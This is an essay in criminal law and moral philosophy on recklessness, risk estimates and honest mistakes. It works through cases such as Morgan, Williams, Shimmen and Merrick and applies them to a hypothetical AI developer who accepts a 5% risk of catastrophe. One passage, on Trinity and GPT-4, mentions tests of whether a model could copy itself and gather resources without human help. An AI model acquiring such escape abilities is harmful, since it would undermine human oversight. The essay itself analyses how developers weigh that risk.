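In *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* (2006), Zimmerman concedes that there may be no very helpful answer for people who do not know what they ought to do. Littlejohn also objects that Zimmerman counts a person's evidence about values as well as about facts. He describes a father who refuses his daughter a vaccine because it would make premarital sex safer. If the father's warped moral outlook is part of his evidence, Zimmerman's view could justify the refusal. An evidence-based account protects other people from the director's bad values only if her evidence about values does not count or counts against her.

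The dispute between Graham and Zimmerman matters less to a charge of recklessness than to moral theory. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* raises the possibility that both sides think conscientious people ultimately care about how things turn out, and that the sensible way to pursue good outcomes is to act on the evidence. Zimmerman would say that a doctor who guessed and was lucky acted wrongly, while an objectivist could say that she was to blame but did not act wrongly, and either could call her reckless.

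### Whose probability is the risk?

The fact-relative standpoint also has a problem with risk. Ferzan, in *Will the Real Paul Robinson Please Stand Up?*, imagines Alice speeding through an intersection at 100 miles an hour. Anyone would call that risky. But someone who knew every fact would know whether Alice was going to hit anybody, so they would see either a certain death or no danger. A probability of 5% or 20% exists only for people with incomplete information. The size of a risk therefore depends on whose information counts.

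Alexander and Ferzan judge a risk by the actor's own beliefs. Walen (2010), in *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, traces their view to a concern with control. On this view, people can choose which risks to run but not what results from their actions, and they can choose only among the risks they are aware of.

Alexander and Ferzan also argue that any other measure is arbitrary. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have known. If that person knows only what the defendant knew, the comparison brings in no further facts. If the reasonable person knows everything, he will never cause an unjustified harm, and no real person can match him. Alexander and Ferzan see no principled place to stop in between. Walen replies that the test can stop at what the defendant would have noticed if she had been reasonably attentive to other people's needs all along. A parent who leaves a small child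 in the bath to answer the door may not think of drowning at that moment, but an attentive parent would have learned about the danger long before the doorbell rang.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek offers a more exact test. He measures a risk by the highest probability of harm that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand from the evidence available to the defendant. This excludes hindsight, facts that nobody in the defendant's position could have discovered, and the defendant's own estimate if it was unreasonable. By this test, the director took a 20% risk, although she believed it was 5%.

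Findlay Stark, a criminal law scholar at Cambridge, wants to build a similar standard into the definition of recklessness. Stark would call a defendant reckless only if she believed that her conduct carried the risk, her belief was reasonable, and she went ahead in a way that showed insufficient concern for others. The second condition is unusual because it makes a reasonable belief necessary for liability, whereas defendants more often have to show that their beliefs were reasonable to escape liability.

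He develops the idea from an English arson case, R v Parker (1993). Parker lodged in a semi-detached house. He set fire to the sofa while the tenant was out, hoping the council would have to find her a better home. Prosecutors charged him with damaging property while reckless about endangering life. Parker pointed out that the neighbours in the other half had not been at home, so their lives were never in danger. The argument fails because the offence requires only recklessness about endangering life, not actual danger to anybody.

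The real Parker said he had not thought about the neighbours, but Stark supposes that he believed they might be at home. On that version, Parker is reckless by Alexander and Ferzan's standard because he knowingly ran an unjustified risk, and by Stark's because anyone in his position could reasonably have believed the same thing. Stark supposes a 10% chance that the neighbours were in and a 50% chance that the fire would kill them if they were, which makes a 5% chance of death. An identical arsonist who lit the same fire with the neighbours at home would have had worse luck than Parker, but his choice would have been no worse.

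The two standards can give different verdicts, as in an example that Stark takes from another criminal law scholar, Paul Robinson. A law professor and single parent, whom Stark calls Kasper, takes his children to a conference in Tel Aviv. Television reports have shown what looks like a war zone, and he believes he is putting the children in serious danger, but he is eager to attend. On arrival he learns that all the violence is in Ramallah and that Tel Aviv is safe. By Alexander and Ferzan's standard, Kasper recklessly endangered his children. Robinson expects most people to think Kasper should not be convicted, because the danger was only in his mind.

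Stark's answer depends on how reasonable Kasper's mistake was. If an ordinarily well-informed person might have feared that the violence would reach Tel Aviv, Stark thinks Kasper was lucky, like Parker, and deserves punishment. If nobody with a basic knowledge of the world would have feared that, Stark would acquit him.

### Estimates that are too high or too low

Stark's requirement protects people who see danger where there is no good reason to see any. He defends it largely as a limit on state power. Police and jurors normally infer what a person believed from how dangerous the conduct was. If a groundless fear could make harmless conduct criminal, the authorities would have to investigate people's private thoughts, often with only a confession as evidence. Stark accepts that some guilty people would go free. If Kasper's belief were absurd, a friend could still blame him for choosing a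 conference over what he took to be his children's safety, but it would not follow that he should have a criminal record.

Stark makes an exception for people who overestimate a risk that was unjustified anyway. Carrie drives past a school at 50 mph in a 30 mph zone, thinking that it is break time and that she may well kill a child. The children are obviously in class. She has overestimated the danger, but driving at that speed was still too dangerous to justify, so she is reckless about the lower risk. Sally, by contrast, believes that driving at the speed limit is extremely dangerous but does it anyway. When a pedestrian steps out of a hidden alley and dies, Stark would not call her reckless, because the risk it was reasonable to see was acceptable.

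People who underestimate a risk get no such exception because they do not need one. For Stark, someone who unreasonably thinks a risk is smaller than it is cannot be reckless about the part she failed to see, though she may be negligent. Alexander and Ferzan would not punish her for that part. Under Oberdiek's test, however, an unreasonably low estimate does not reduce the risk she has to justify, though this does not settle whether her failure to see the full risk should count as recklessness or negligence.

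Walen argues that Alexander and Ferzan cannot consistently excuse someone who underestimates a risk. They say that a person who overlooks a danger cannot simply choose, at that moment, to notice it. Walen replies that a callous person also cannot simply choose to see that she cares too little about others, yet Alexander and Ferzan hold her culpable for acting on that attitude. They acknowledge in a footnote that they can only assert the difference between mistakes about facts and mistakes about what justifies a risk. Walen concludes that people can be culpable for both. His argument is strongest where the low estimate results from earlier choices, such as deciding not to look into a danger, and weaker where someone took proper care and still underestimated the risk.

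Whether the director's underestimate matters depends on how large a risk the benefits could justify. The table compares two possible limits on that risk, assuming that the benefits arrived as she hoped, no harm followed, and she had no better option.

| Standpoint | The risk she took | If the benefits justify at most 10% | If the benefits justify at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-relative | 5% | Not wrong | Wrong |
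| Evidence-relative | 20% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Fact-relative | None | Not wrong | Not wrong |

If the limit on acceptable risk is 10%, a finding of recklessness depends on whether the court uses the director's estimate of 5% or the figure of 20%. A court that used her estimate would not find her reckless, and her critics would have to show that she was negligent in arriving at so low a figure. If the limit is 1%, her critics don't need to dispute her estimate, because even 5% is too high. The director cannot set the limit herself, for the reasons courts give when they refuse to let defendants decide what justifies a risk.

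Suppose instead that she believed the risk was 20%, the evidence supported only 5%, and the limit was 10%. Alexander and Ferzan would call her reckless for going ahead. Stark would not, because a reasonable estimate of the risk would have been within the limit. Many people would still think badly of a director who was willing to take what she believed was a 20% risk of disaster.

### When nothing goes wrong

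By the fact-relative standard, the director is in the clear whichever limit applies. Pointing to the good result is still not a good defence, as Zimmerman's version of Jackson's case shows. A doctor is driving to a patient who needs her. One road will certainly get her there in 30 minutes. Of the two others, one takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours because of roadworks, but she does not know which is which. She tosses a coin between those two, for an average journey of more than 72 minutes, and happens to pick the fast one. The patient is glad to see her five minutes early. Zimmerman thinks the patient could still reasonably be very angry if he learned about the coin, and that she wronged him by tossing it.

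The people who built the first atomic bomb took a risk of this kind with far more at stake. Häggström (2025) recalls in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that, as the first test approached, some physicists could not quite rule out that the explosion would set off a chain reaction, igniting the atmosphere and ending life on Earth. Most of those involved thought this very unlikely. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues looked into it more closely and also found ignition very unlikely. But they cautioned in the last sentence of their report that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which made further work "highly desirable".

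The Trinity test went ahead in New Mexico in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite. Scientists now know that it could not have, so in the fact-relative sense there was never any danger of it. Häggström points out that the people in charge did not know that. The report is dated 1946, so they cannot have read it in that form before the test. Still, if specialists wanted more work on the question a year after a successful explosion, it can hardly have been settled beforehand.

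Whether the test was reckless depends on how small the remaining chance of ignition reasonably looked in July 1945, and on how much harm a delay would have done in the middle of a war. A chance of one in a billion would be much easier to defend than one in a thousand. Any defence of the decision has to weigh the risk against the harm of delay, using what people knew at the time. The impossibility of ignition could not have been their reason for going ahead, since nobody had yet established it.

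Häggström compares Trinity to OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company's technical report concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help, but added that these risks needed further research. OpenAI released it anyway, and no catastrophe followed. As with Trinity, whether the release was justified depends on how strong the evidence was that the model lacked these abilities.

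A good outcome is also weak evidence that the risk was small. The director would avoid catastrophe four times out of five if its true chance was 20%, and nineteen times out of twenty if it was 5%. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should, after one success, raise the probability of the lower one only from 50% to about 54%. And if the catastrophe is human extinction, people will only ever be able to review the gambles they survived.

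Outcomes may still affect how severely the law should punish. If Nathan Hall had flown off the same knoll at Vail and missed Allen Cobb, he would have skied just as dangerously, but he could not have been charged with homicide. Walen defends this sort of difference because he thinks that punishment vindicates people who have actually suffered harm, and that a state which tried to punish every culpable risk would have to intrude unbearably on people's lives. But he would hold people responsible for the harm only if they had already chosen wrongly. On his view, the director may be punished less if by luck no one is harmed, but that luck doesn't make her choice a good one.

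## Honest mistakes about facts that would justify the risk

The director's best reply to her critics is that if her company stops, a less careful rival will build the system first. If that is true, it may justify her 5% risk. Suppose she honestly believes it and is wrong, because the rival would have been glad to stop too. The definitions of recklessness don't quite cover this case. Under them, the jury considers the circumstances "known" to the accused, and nobody can know something false. The law on mistaken beliefs has developed mainly around defences to violent crime. English courts usually let a person who used force rely on any honest mistake about the facts, while most American states also require the mistake to be reasonable. In both countries the court decides for itself whether the facts as the accused believed them would have justified the act.

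### From Morgan to section 76

The English rule comes from DPP v Morgan, a rape case that the House of Lords decided in 1975 (reported in 1976). In August 1973 William Morgan, a non-commissioned officer in the Royal Air Force, brought three younger airmen home to have sex with his wife. They later said he had told them that she would only pretend to resist. The trial judge told the jury that a belief in her consent was a defence only if it was reasonable. A majority of the Lords held that an honest belief was enough. Rape required an intention to have sex without the woman's consent, or indifference to whether she consented, and a man who honestly believes that she consents has neither. Lord Hailsham thought this followed by "inexorable logic". The Lords still upheld the convictions, because no sensible jury would have believed the airmen.

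The ruling alarmed the public, and in July 1975 the Home Secretary appointed the Advisory Group on the Law on Rape to consider urgently whether the law should change. Parliament reversed the rule for rape in the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A defendant's belief in consent must now be reasonable, and the jury considers any steps he took to find out whether the other person consented. Duff would have convicted men who held unreasonable beliefs in consent even without the new statute, because he thinks such a belief itself shows practical indifference. A good reason for requiring a reasonable belief is that a man can easily ask a woman whether she consents, and she suffers if he guesses wrong.

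Meanwhile the courts had extended Morgan to people who use force to protect themselves or others. Gladstone Williams was on a bus when he saw a man called Mason dragging a youth along the street and hitting him. Williams got off and asked what was going on. Mason had in fact caught the youth stealing a woman's handbag, but he falsely claimed to be a police officer and could not produce a warrant card. Williams punched him, thinking he was saving the youth from a beating. The trial judge told the jury that this belief would excuse Williams only if he had reasonable grounds for it. In *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1983), the Court of Appeal held that this direction was wrong and quashed the conviction.

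Lord Lane, who gave the judgment, said that the jury must judge a defendant on the mistaken facts as he believed them to be. If the belief was unreasonable, that might be a powerful reason to think he was lying, but he could still rely on it if he may really have held it. Four years later the Privy Council approved this in *Beckford v The Queen*, an appeal from Jamaica against a murder conviction. Lord Griffiths acknowledged the fear that defendants would invent beliefs to escape conviction, but said that English experience had shown otherwise. That experience was still short, but juries can also reject a story they find incredible, as the airmen's appeal showed.

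Parliament put the rule into section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*. According to the official notes on *Section 76*, it did not change the existing test. The textbook account, which the UK Supreme Court quoted in *R (on the application of Officer W80) v Director General* (2023), divides that test into a trigger and a response. The trigger is judged subjectively, by what the defendant genuinely believed was happening, and the response objectively, by whether a reasonable person would have used that much force if those beliefs had been true. A man who honestly but mistakenly thinks that a stranger is about to slap him may therefore push the stranger away but may not shoot him, even if he sincerely considers shooting a fair answer to a slap.

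Under section 76, defendants cannot rely on mistakes they made because they had chosen to get drunk, but courts make some allowance for pressure. They take into account that people in danger may not be able to "weigh to a nicety" how much force they need, and they treat an honest and instinctive reaction as strong evidence that the force was reasonable. The director has had months to think, so she could not ask for the same allowance as someone facing a knife. If a court applied this test to her, it would accept her honest belief about the rival and then decide whether a 5% risk of catastrophe was a reasonable response to it.

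English courts have not applied the honest-belief rule to every defence, however. Someone who pleads duress, claiming to have broken the law because of a threat of death or serious injury, must have believed in the threat on reasonable grounds, as the House of Lords confirmed in R v Hasan (2005). The director's claim that circumstances forced her to choose between two dangers is closer to duress and necessity than to self-defence, so an English court might well require her belief to be reasonable.

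### The same mistake in a civil court

An honest but unreasonable mistake can keep a person out of prison but not protect them from other consequences. In December 2015 police surrounded a car near a London court because they had intelligence that the men inside were armed and planned to free two prisoners from a van. A firearms officer known as W80 opened the passenger door and saw Jermaine Baker's hands move towards a bag on his chest. W80 believed Baker was reaching for a gun and shot him dead. The bag contained no gun, though there was an imitation one in the back of the car. Prosecutors decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anybody, but the police watchdog ordered disciplinary proceedings because it considered the officer's honest mistake unreasonable.

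The UK Supreme Court upheld the watchdog's approach, drawing on Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police (2008), a House of Lords case about a civil claim over another fatal police shooting. In that case, Lord Scott said that criminal law exists to punish, and as a general rule should not punish people for the consequences of an honest mistake. But a civil court has to balance the rights of two people. If A attacks B because A unreasonably believes B is about to attack, Lord Scott saw no reason why A's mistake should cancel B's right not to be hurt.

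This stricter test was unpopular with the police. Godwin and Fulford (2025), in *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor*, reported signs of lasting damage to morale, recruitment and retention, and favoured a return to the criminal test in misconduct cases. According to Morning Star's *Chris Kaba's family hits out at misconduct rule change*, the watchdog paused a hearing about another fatal shooting while it waited for changes to the test, and later said the proceedings should not go ahead. The case for leniency is that the public asks armed officers to face danger and make split-second decisions, but the director does neither. Her position also differs from W80's because the people she endangers have done nothing that looks threatening.

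### How the American rules grade a mistake

Simons (2008), in *Self-Defense*, found only four American jurisdictions with a purely subjective test of self-defence. The others generally require a belief that is honest and reasonable. This can be harsh, because a man who carelessly mistakes a toy gun for a real one and kills its owner may lose his defence even to a charge of murder.

The Model Penal Code takes a middle course, which Hawaii copied in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Provisions generally applicable to justification* (1972). Under section 3.09(2), an honest belief that force is necessary can be a defence, but a person who was negligent in forming the belief loses the defence for crimes of negligence, and one who was reckless loses it for crimes of recklessness too. The man who carelessly mistook the toy gun for a real one is therefore guilty of negligent homicide but not murder.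 If he knew that the gun might well be a toy and fired without looking properly, he could be guilty of reckless manslaughter. Hawaii's legislators then undid much of this by requiring beliefs to be reasonable. According to the official commentary, the copied section now seems contrary to what they intended.

Self-defence fits the director's case poorly because she is not using force against the rival. Section 3.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, the defence for choosing the lesser of two evils, fits better, though the court still decides which harm is worse. According to a textbook on the Code, this defence can cover even homicide, because the drafters thought the law should sometimes allow a person to kill to save a larger number of people.

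Section 3.02 also applies the grading rule to people who recklessly or negligently create the emergency or misjudge whether their action is necessary. In the textbook's example, a man recklessly starts a fire that threatens a row of houses, then deliberately burns someone else's property to stop it spreading. He is justified in burning the property, but prosecutors can still charge him with a crime of recklessness for starting the fire.

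These rules look circular when the charge is recklessness. The director was reckless only if she took her risk without a justification, and she says the rival provides one. Under the Code, her belief about the rival doesn't count if she was reckless in forming it. So it seems the jury has to know whether she was reckless before it can decide whether she was reckless.

The reasoning is no longer circular once the jury separates the risk that her belief about the rival is false from the risk that her system causes a catastrophe. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Ronald Sexton* (1999) shows how a judge can explain this. Sexton, aged 15, shot and killed 17-year-old Alquadir Matthews with a pistol that Matthews had handed to him. Sexton said Matthews had told him it was empty, and he never checked. A jury convicted him of reckless manslaughter, but an appeals court overturned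 the verdict, partly because of what the judge had told the jury about mistakes. The state Supreme Court agreed that the case had to return to the trial court.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey suggested telling the new jury to acquit Sexton unless the state proved that he was reckless in forming his belief that the gun was unloaded. If the state also proved that he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of killing someone, the jury should convict. Sexton had never owned or fired a gun, and an expert agreed that a novice might assume that a pistol without its magazine was empty. On that evidence, a jury could find that he was careless, but not reckless, about whether the gun was loaded.

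A person can be reckless in forming a sincere belief, because she can believe something while aware that she may be wrong. The director may believe that the rival will go ahead, while knowing that she has never asked and that there is a fair chance it would stop. A jury could find that she recklessly ignored that chance. If it never crossed her mind that she might be wrong, her mistake about the rival is negligent at worst on the standard account, however little she did to check.

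### The Criminal Damage Act and the pink paint

Parliament has once gone further, in section 5 of the *Criminal Damage Act 1971*, and let defendants rely on their own view of whether their response was reasonable. A person who damages somebody else's property has a lawful excuse if he did it to protect property, believing that it needed immediate protection and that his way of protecting it was reasonable. He also has one if he believed that the owner would have consented had the owner known of the damage and its circumstances. Under section 5(3), it is "immaterial whether a belief is justified or not if it is honestly held".

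The rule has helped some undeserving people. In Jaggard v Dickinson (1981), a very drunk woman broke a window to get into a house she mistook for the home of a friend who let her treat that home as her own. The High Court quashed her conviction, although she made the mistake because she was drunk. Section 76 does not let a defendant rely on such a mistake in a case of self-defence.

Climate protesters later tried to rely on the same section. In 2020, members of the group Beyond Politics threw pink paint at the offices of four charities and four political parties. One defendant, known in court as C, said the people in charge of the buildings would have consented if they had understood the climate emergency and been "emotionally engaged". The trial judge found no evidence for a defence of necessity or protection of property, but he let the jury consider C's belief that they would have consented,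 and the jury acquitted her.

The Attorney General asked for a ruling on the law that would not affect the acquittal. In *Attorney General's Reference On A Point Of Law No. 1 Of 2023* (2024), the Court of Appeal accepted that C's belief only had to be honest, but held that what counts as a "circumstance" of the damage is partly an objective question. A stranger who smashes a car window to free a child on a hot day can rely on the child's danger, because it is directly connected with breaking the glass. C could rely on the damage being part of a protest about climate change, but not on how serious climate change is or why people should act on it. The court held that the circumstances must be those of the damage, not the defendant, and these were her opinions.

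The court also ruled that C had to be sure that the owners *would* have consented at the time, not that they should have consented or that the paint might persuade them. Some AI developers may feel that the public would accept the risk if it understood what the technology could do. On this reasoning, even a law as generous as section 5 would not let those developers rely on agreement they hoped to win later.

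Section 5 weakens the claim that criminal law could never let a person's own view of what is reasonable decide a case. But Parliament allowed this only for damage to property, where an owner can usually repair the loss. Section 1(2) of the same Act, reprinted in the Sentencing Council's *Annex E*, creates a more serious offence of damaging property while intending to endanger life or being reckless about whether life would be endangered. Parker, the lodger who set fire to the sofa, faced this charge, which the rule in section 5 does not cover. A director whose project might kill people is asking for the leniency of section 5 in the kind of case that Parliament left out.

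### "Someone less careful will build it"

People at several AI companies have defended their work with versions of the director's claim about her rival. The claim combines a prediction with a value judgement. The prediction is that the rival will build a more dangerous system if she stops, and that building hers will prevent this. The table extends the earlier example, in which her system carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and the rival's carries 10%. If both companies build and the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%.

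| What the rival would do | Total risk if she builds | Total risk if she stops |
|---|---|---|
| Build only if she stops | 5% | 10% |
| Build whatever she does | 14.5% | 10% |
| Build only if she builds | 14.5% | 0% |

Her defence works only in the first row. In the third, she creates the race she cites as her reason for racing. If she thinks only the first and third rows are possible, she has to be at least 74% sure of the first before building reduces the total risk. Suppose she is honestly 90% sure, but the evidence supports only 50%. Building then lowers the risk from 9% to about 6% if judged by her belief, but raises it from 5% to nearly 10% if judged by the evidence. A court that followed Williams would use her 90%, while a court in most American states would ask whether she had reasonable grounds for it. She could look for such grounds by asking the rival whether it would agree to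 stop if others could verify that she had stopped too.

Her value judgement is that she may impose a 5% risk on people who have not agreed to it to save them from a 10% risk. This assumes that creating a danger oneself is no worse than failing to prevent someone else from creating a larger one, though it seems easier to accept than trading lives for cures because the same harm is on both sides. She may also call others "less careful" when she actually has a different preference, such as wanting a company in her own country to control the technology. The court would decide both points, even if she was honest.

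Even if the court agreed with the director about the values, she would still have to show that going ahead was necessary. According to Simons, American law usually requires a person claiming self-defence to have reasonably believed that the harm would otherwise happen immediately and that no less forceful alternative was available. The director may have several alternatives. Her company could offer the rival its safety methods, press governments for a limit that binds both companies, or build something less capable. She doesn't have to try options that would clearly fail, but she cannot call her choice necessary if she never considered the alternatives.

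The law varies on how soon the danger must come. The Model Penal Code does not require it to be imminent. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, even though it knew the weaker one would die, because both would otherwise have died within months. Lord Justice Brooke said that necessity applied only if the evil was inevitable and irreparable, and the harm done to avoid it was no more than reasonably necessary and not out of proportion to it. The twins' doctors could predict with confidence what would happen if they did nothing. A forecast that a competitor will finish a more dangerous system in two years, and that nobody will stop it, is much less certain.

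The director's argument also depends on how other people will react to what she does. In Hill and Hall (1989), two people had planned to cut the fence of an American naval base in Wales, near where they lived. They believed that the Americans would decide the base was insecure and close it, and that the Soviet Union would then have no reason to launch a nuclear attack on the area. The judges accepted that this belief was honest, but held that cutting the fence was too remote from protecting the pair's homes. There may be fewer steps between the director's system and the safety she promised if the rival has said publicly that it will hold back. Without evidence like that, a court could think the connection was just as remote.

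The director's mistake would also harm bystanders. According to McMahan's *Self-Defense and Culpability* (2005), Ferzan argues that a defender's mistakes about how much force he needs should not count against him if the attacker is really to blame. McMahan finds this attractive because the person who caused the emergency suffers the harm from the error, but he thinks it is too hard on some defenders. He imagines a villain who tricks an innocent woman into pointing a loaded gun at a man, and persuades the man that she is a dangerous psychopath. To the man, everything looks as it would if she were guilty, so McMahan thinks the law has to let him defend himself. This example supports leniency towards people who mistake the innocent for attackers, but the director knows that the people she puts at risk are bystanders. The Code withholds its self-defence justification from people who recklessly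 endanger bystanders, even when they are right about the attacker.

The Code's rule about creating an emergency may be the hardest for her to satisfy. Her counterpart at the rival firm may be telling critics the same story about her company, so that each firm cites the other's decision to go ahead as evidence that it cannot stop. If she knew that one of her own earlier launches was likely to start such a race and went ahead without good reason, she would be like the man who recklessly started the fire. Even if the danger from the rival was real by the time she decided to build, she could not use it under section 3.02 to answer a charge of recklessness.

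## Believing that precautions have removed the risk

The director could also answer her critics by saying that her company tests its systems and can switch them off, so the danger has gone. This argument denies that she knowingly took a risk, whereas citing a justifying fact admits the risk and defends taking it. Several English defendants tried the same argument in the 1980s and 1990s, when the definition of recklessness seemed to leave a gap for them.

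### The gap in the Caldwell test

The definition came from Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Caldwell, which the House of Lords decided in 1981. Caldwell had got drunk and set fire to a hotel, and he said it had never crossed his mind that he might be endangering the guests. Lord Diplock did not accept this as a defence. He held that a person is reckless about damaging property if he creates an obvious risk of damage and either gives no thought to the possibility of a risk or recognises some risk and goes ahead anyway. Lawyers call these two alternatives the limbs of the definition.

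A person who thinks about the danger and wrongly concludes that there is none meets neither condition, because he has given it thought and has not recognised a risk. This gap is called the recklessness lacuna. Duff infers that Lord Diplock did not mean to count such a person as reckless, because otherwise creating an obvious risk would have been enough by itself and the two conditions would have had no purpose.

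The law professor Edward Griew gave two examples soon after the ruling. In one, a man considers whether his act might damage someone's property and mistakenly decides that it could not. In the other, which Griew thought more likely to happen, a man called N knows that his act will be dangerous unless he takes precautions. He takes some and expects them to eliminate the danger, but anyone else could see that they are inadequate. Griew thought neither man was reckless, because evidence that a person was conscientious displaces the inference that he did not care. The director who relies on her tests and off switch is in N's position.

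R v Lamb (1967) is the best case for the gap. Lamb pointed a revolver at his friend as a joke. Two chambers held bullets, but neither was opposite the barrel, and Lamb did not know that pulling the trigger would turn the cylinder. When he pulled it, the gun fired and killed his friend. Glanville Williams, in *The unresolved problem of recklessness*, thinks it would be a travesty to call Lamb reckless when he had done everything he thought necessary to satisfy himself that there was no risk.

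Williams nevertheless came to doubt that courts could maintain the gap. He describes a driver who flings open his car door without looking and hits a cyclist. The driver may have failed to think about the danger, or he may have assumed that the road was clear. Nobody opens a car door believing that it will cause an accident, so in a sense he had ruled the danger out. Under Caldwell he would be reckless if he had not thought about the danger, but innocent if he had consciously and wrongly concluded that there was none, and a jury could hardly tell which had happened. Williams blamed Caldwell for this problem and wanted the courts to return to asking whether the defendant knew of the risk.

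Others thought the gap too generous. *Recklessness* (Crosby, 2008) reports that the criminal law scholar Diane Birch saw no justification for acquitting a driver whose faith in his ability to avoid danger "displays an arrogance bordering on lunacy". Birch also pointed out that excusing a mistaken belief in safety assumes the person would have stopped if he had known the truth, when some people would have carried on.

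### A kick at a shop window

The best-known attempt to use the gap was Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset v Shimmen (1986). Shimmen, who held a green belt and a yellow belt in a Korean martial art, was showing off to his friends by pretending to kick a plate-glass shop window. To be safe, he aimed to miss by two inches instead of his usual two millimetres, and he believed he had "eliminated as much risk as possible". He broke the window. Magistrates acquitted him of criminal damage because he had considered the risk and thought he had dealt with it, but the prosecution appealed and the High Court held that he was guilty.

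Mr Justice Taylor accepted that there might be a gap for someone who thinks from the start that his act is safe, but he did not think it covered N. In his view, N knew what kind of risk his act would carry without adequate precautions, so he had recognised some risk and acted anyway.

Duff calls this argument untenable. Shimmen thought a kick that would miss by two millimetres was too risky, so he made one that he expected to miss by two inches. The court should have asked how risky he thought the second kick was. Suppose an electrician knows that mains current can kill and tries to switch it off, but uses the wrong fuse box, believing it is the right one. On the court's reasoning, she has recognised the risk of electrocution and gone ahead regardless. Birch noticed that this reasoning is also unfair to someone who sees the need for precautions and does his incompetent best to take them.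 That person could not use the gap, while someone who confidently believes that no precautions are needed still could, even though the first may be the better person.

Duff and Williams both think a court could have convicted Shimmen on a better ground. By his own account he had eliminated only as much risk as possible, so he knew that some was left. Duff argues that even a slight risk to another person's property is unreasonable if the only reason for taking it is to impress one's friends. That makes Shimmen reckless on the standard account, so Caldwell isn't needed to convict him. Crosby reads the High Court's decision similarly, as a finding that the magistrates had misunderstood Shimmen's evidence. Williams finds the judgment less clear, because it switches between "eliminate" and "minimise" as if they meant the same thing. He thinks the court might have sent the case back to the magistrates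 to find out which Shimmen believed he had done.

Williams also suggests a way to test whether Shimmen believed there was no risk. A prosecutor could have asked him whether he would have kicked as hard towards his baby's head, relying on his ability to stop within an inch of it. If not, he knew that his foot might travel further than he intended. People can be convinced of their own skill and still know that it occasionally fails them. A refusal would not be conclusive, since a parent might recoil from the idea even if he was certain of the kick, but someone who claimed that there was literally no risk would find it hard to explain.

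Reducing a risk still matters because the remaining risk may be small enough to justify, as it can be when a surgeon operates on a consenting patient. Shimmen had no justification for the risk he took, and the owner of the window had not agreed to the demonstration. Williams would let the court decide which risks are small enough to ignore. He calls a defendant reckless if the defendant sees "the faintest glimmer" of a risk that a prudent person would not run, and runs it.

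### Six minutes with a live cable

A precaution can also come too late. In the Court of Appeal case *Regina v David Stephen Merrick* (1995), the defendant had fallen out with a cable television company in Nottingham and offered to remove its old equipment from people's homes. In April 1992 a householder gave him written permission to take away a box in her front garden that boosted the television signal. Merrick knew that removing it would expose a live mains cable, and he had brought cement and other materials to bury the cable. He estimated that it was exposed for about six minutes.

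Prosecutors charged Merrick with damaging property while reckless about endangering life, an offence to which the householder's permission was no defence. They called evidence that he had buried the cable badly, in rubble and screwed-up newspaper under cement that came away easily. But the danger had to come from the damage itself, which was complete once the cable lay exposed, so the quality of the burial was irrelevant. The trial judge ruled that precautions could help Merrick only if he had taken them before he did the damage. Merrick then pleaded guilty and received a nine-month suspended sentence.

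Merrick's lawyer argued on appeal that he fell within the gap in Caldwell, since he had thought about the danger and brought what he needed to deal with it. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that a person could rely on the gap only if they had taken steps to prevent the risk from arising, and Merrick had remedied a risk he had already created.

The rule is sound, because plans to make something safe later cannot show that it is safe now, though they may show that the danger will be brief. But it fits Merrick less well than the judges suggested. He testified that he had seen no risk at any stage, because he would not have done the work if he had not been competent. If he stood over the cable the whole time, sure that nobody could touch it, he was taking a precaution from the start. He lost because he admitted in cross-examination that exposing the cable had created a risk. Without that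 admission, the court would have had to decide what he believed about those six minutes.

### Mistakes about a particular fact

The House of Lords discussed the gap in *Regina v Reid* (1992), a driver's appeal against his conviction for causing death by reckless driving. The judges kept the existing test, which Lord Diplock had modelled on Caldwell, but accepted that some mistaken drivers might not be reckless. Lord Keith mentioned those who act under an "understandable and excusable mistake". Lord Goff accepted that a dangerous driver might not be reckless if he had considered the risk and concluded that there was none. He disliked calling this a "loophole" or "lacuna" because, in his view, the law had never treated all dangerous driving as reckless.

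Lord Goff expected the plea to carry weight only if the driver could point to a specific false belief that, if true, would have made his driving safe. For example, a man might drive at a normal speed the wrong way down a one-way street because he thinks it is two-way. He can name his mistake, and others can check whether a missing sign might have misled him. The electrician at the wrong fuse box could do the same by producing a misleading label. Shimmen could point only to his confidence in his own skill, which is much harder for others to check. This difficulty may partly explain why, as Crosby found, nobody had ever successfully argued for the gap.

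### When misplaced confidence kills

R v G closed the gap in 2003 by abolishing the test that had created it. A person must now be aware of a risk to be reckless, so anyone who sincerely believes that there is none is not reckless. What was an exception to Caldwell is now the ordinary rule. English courts use the R v G definition for any offence that expressly mentions recklessness, unless a statute defines the word differently, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness*. If Shimmen kicked the window today, the magistrates would have to acquit him if they thought he might have believed that there was no risk, however foolish the belief, but they could still convict him if he told them again that he had eliminated as much risk as possible.

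Someone whose unreasonable confidence causes a death can still be guilty of a serious crime. In *R v Adomako* (1994), decided by the House of Lords, an anaesthetist failed to recognise that his patient had become disconnected from the ventilator, and the patient died from lack of oxygen. The offence was gross negligence manslaughter, which does not require proof that the defendant knew of any danger. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, sets out the requirements in *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*. The defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care and caused the death by negligently breaching it. The risk of death must have been serious, and obvious enough for any sensible person doing the defendant's job to foresee it. The conduct must also have been "truly exceptionally bad", and even a very serious error of judgement is not enough.

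A sincere belief in safety does not defeat this charge, but it can affect how bad the jury thinks the conduct was. In 2003 the High Court discussed an earlier case against two doctors, Prentice and Sullman, and thought the jury could count in Prentice's favour that he was inexperienced, had been reluctant to give the treatment and did not know it was likely to kill. Prosecutors also look for evidence against the defendant, such as evidence that he overrode a proven safety system or ignored colleagues who warned of serious danger.

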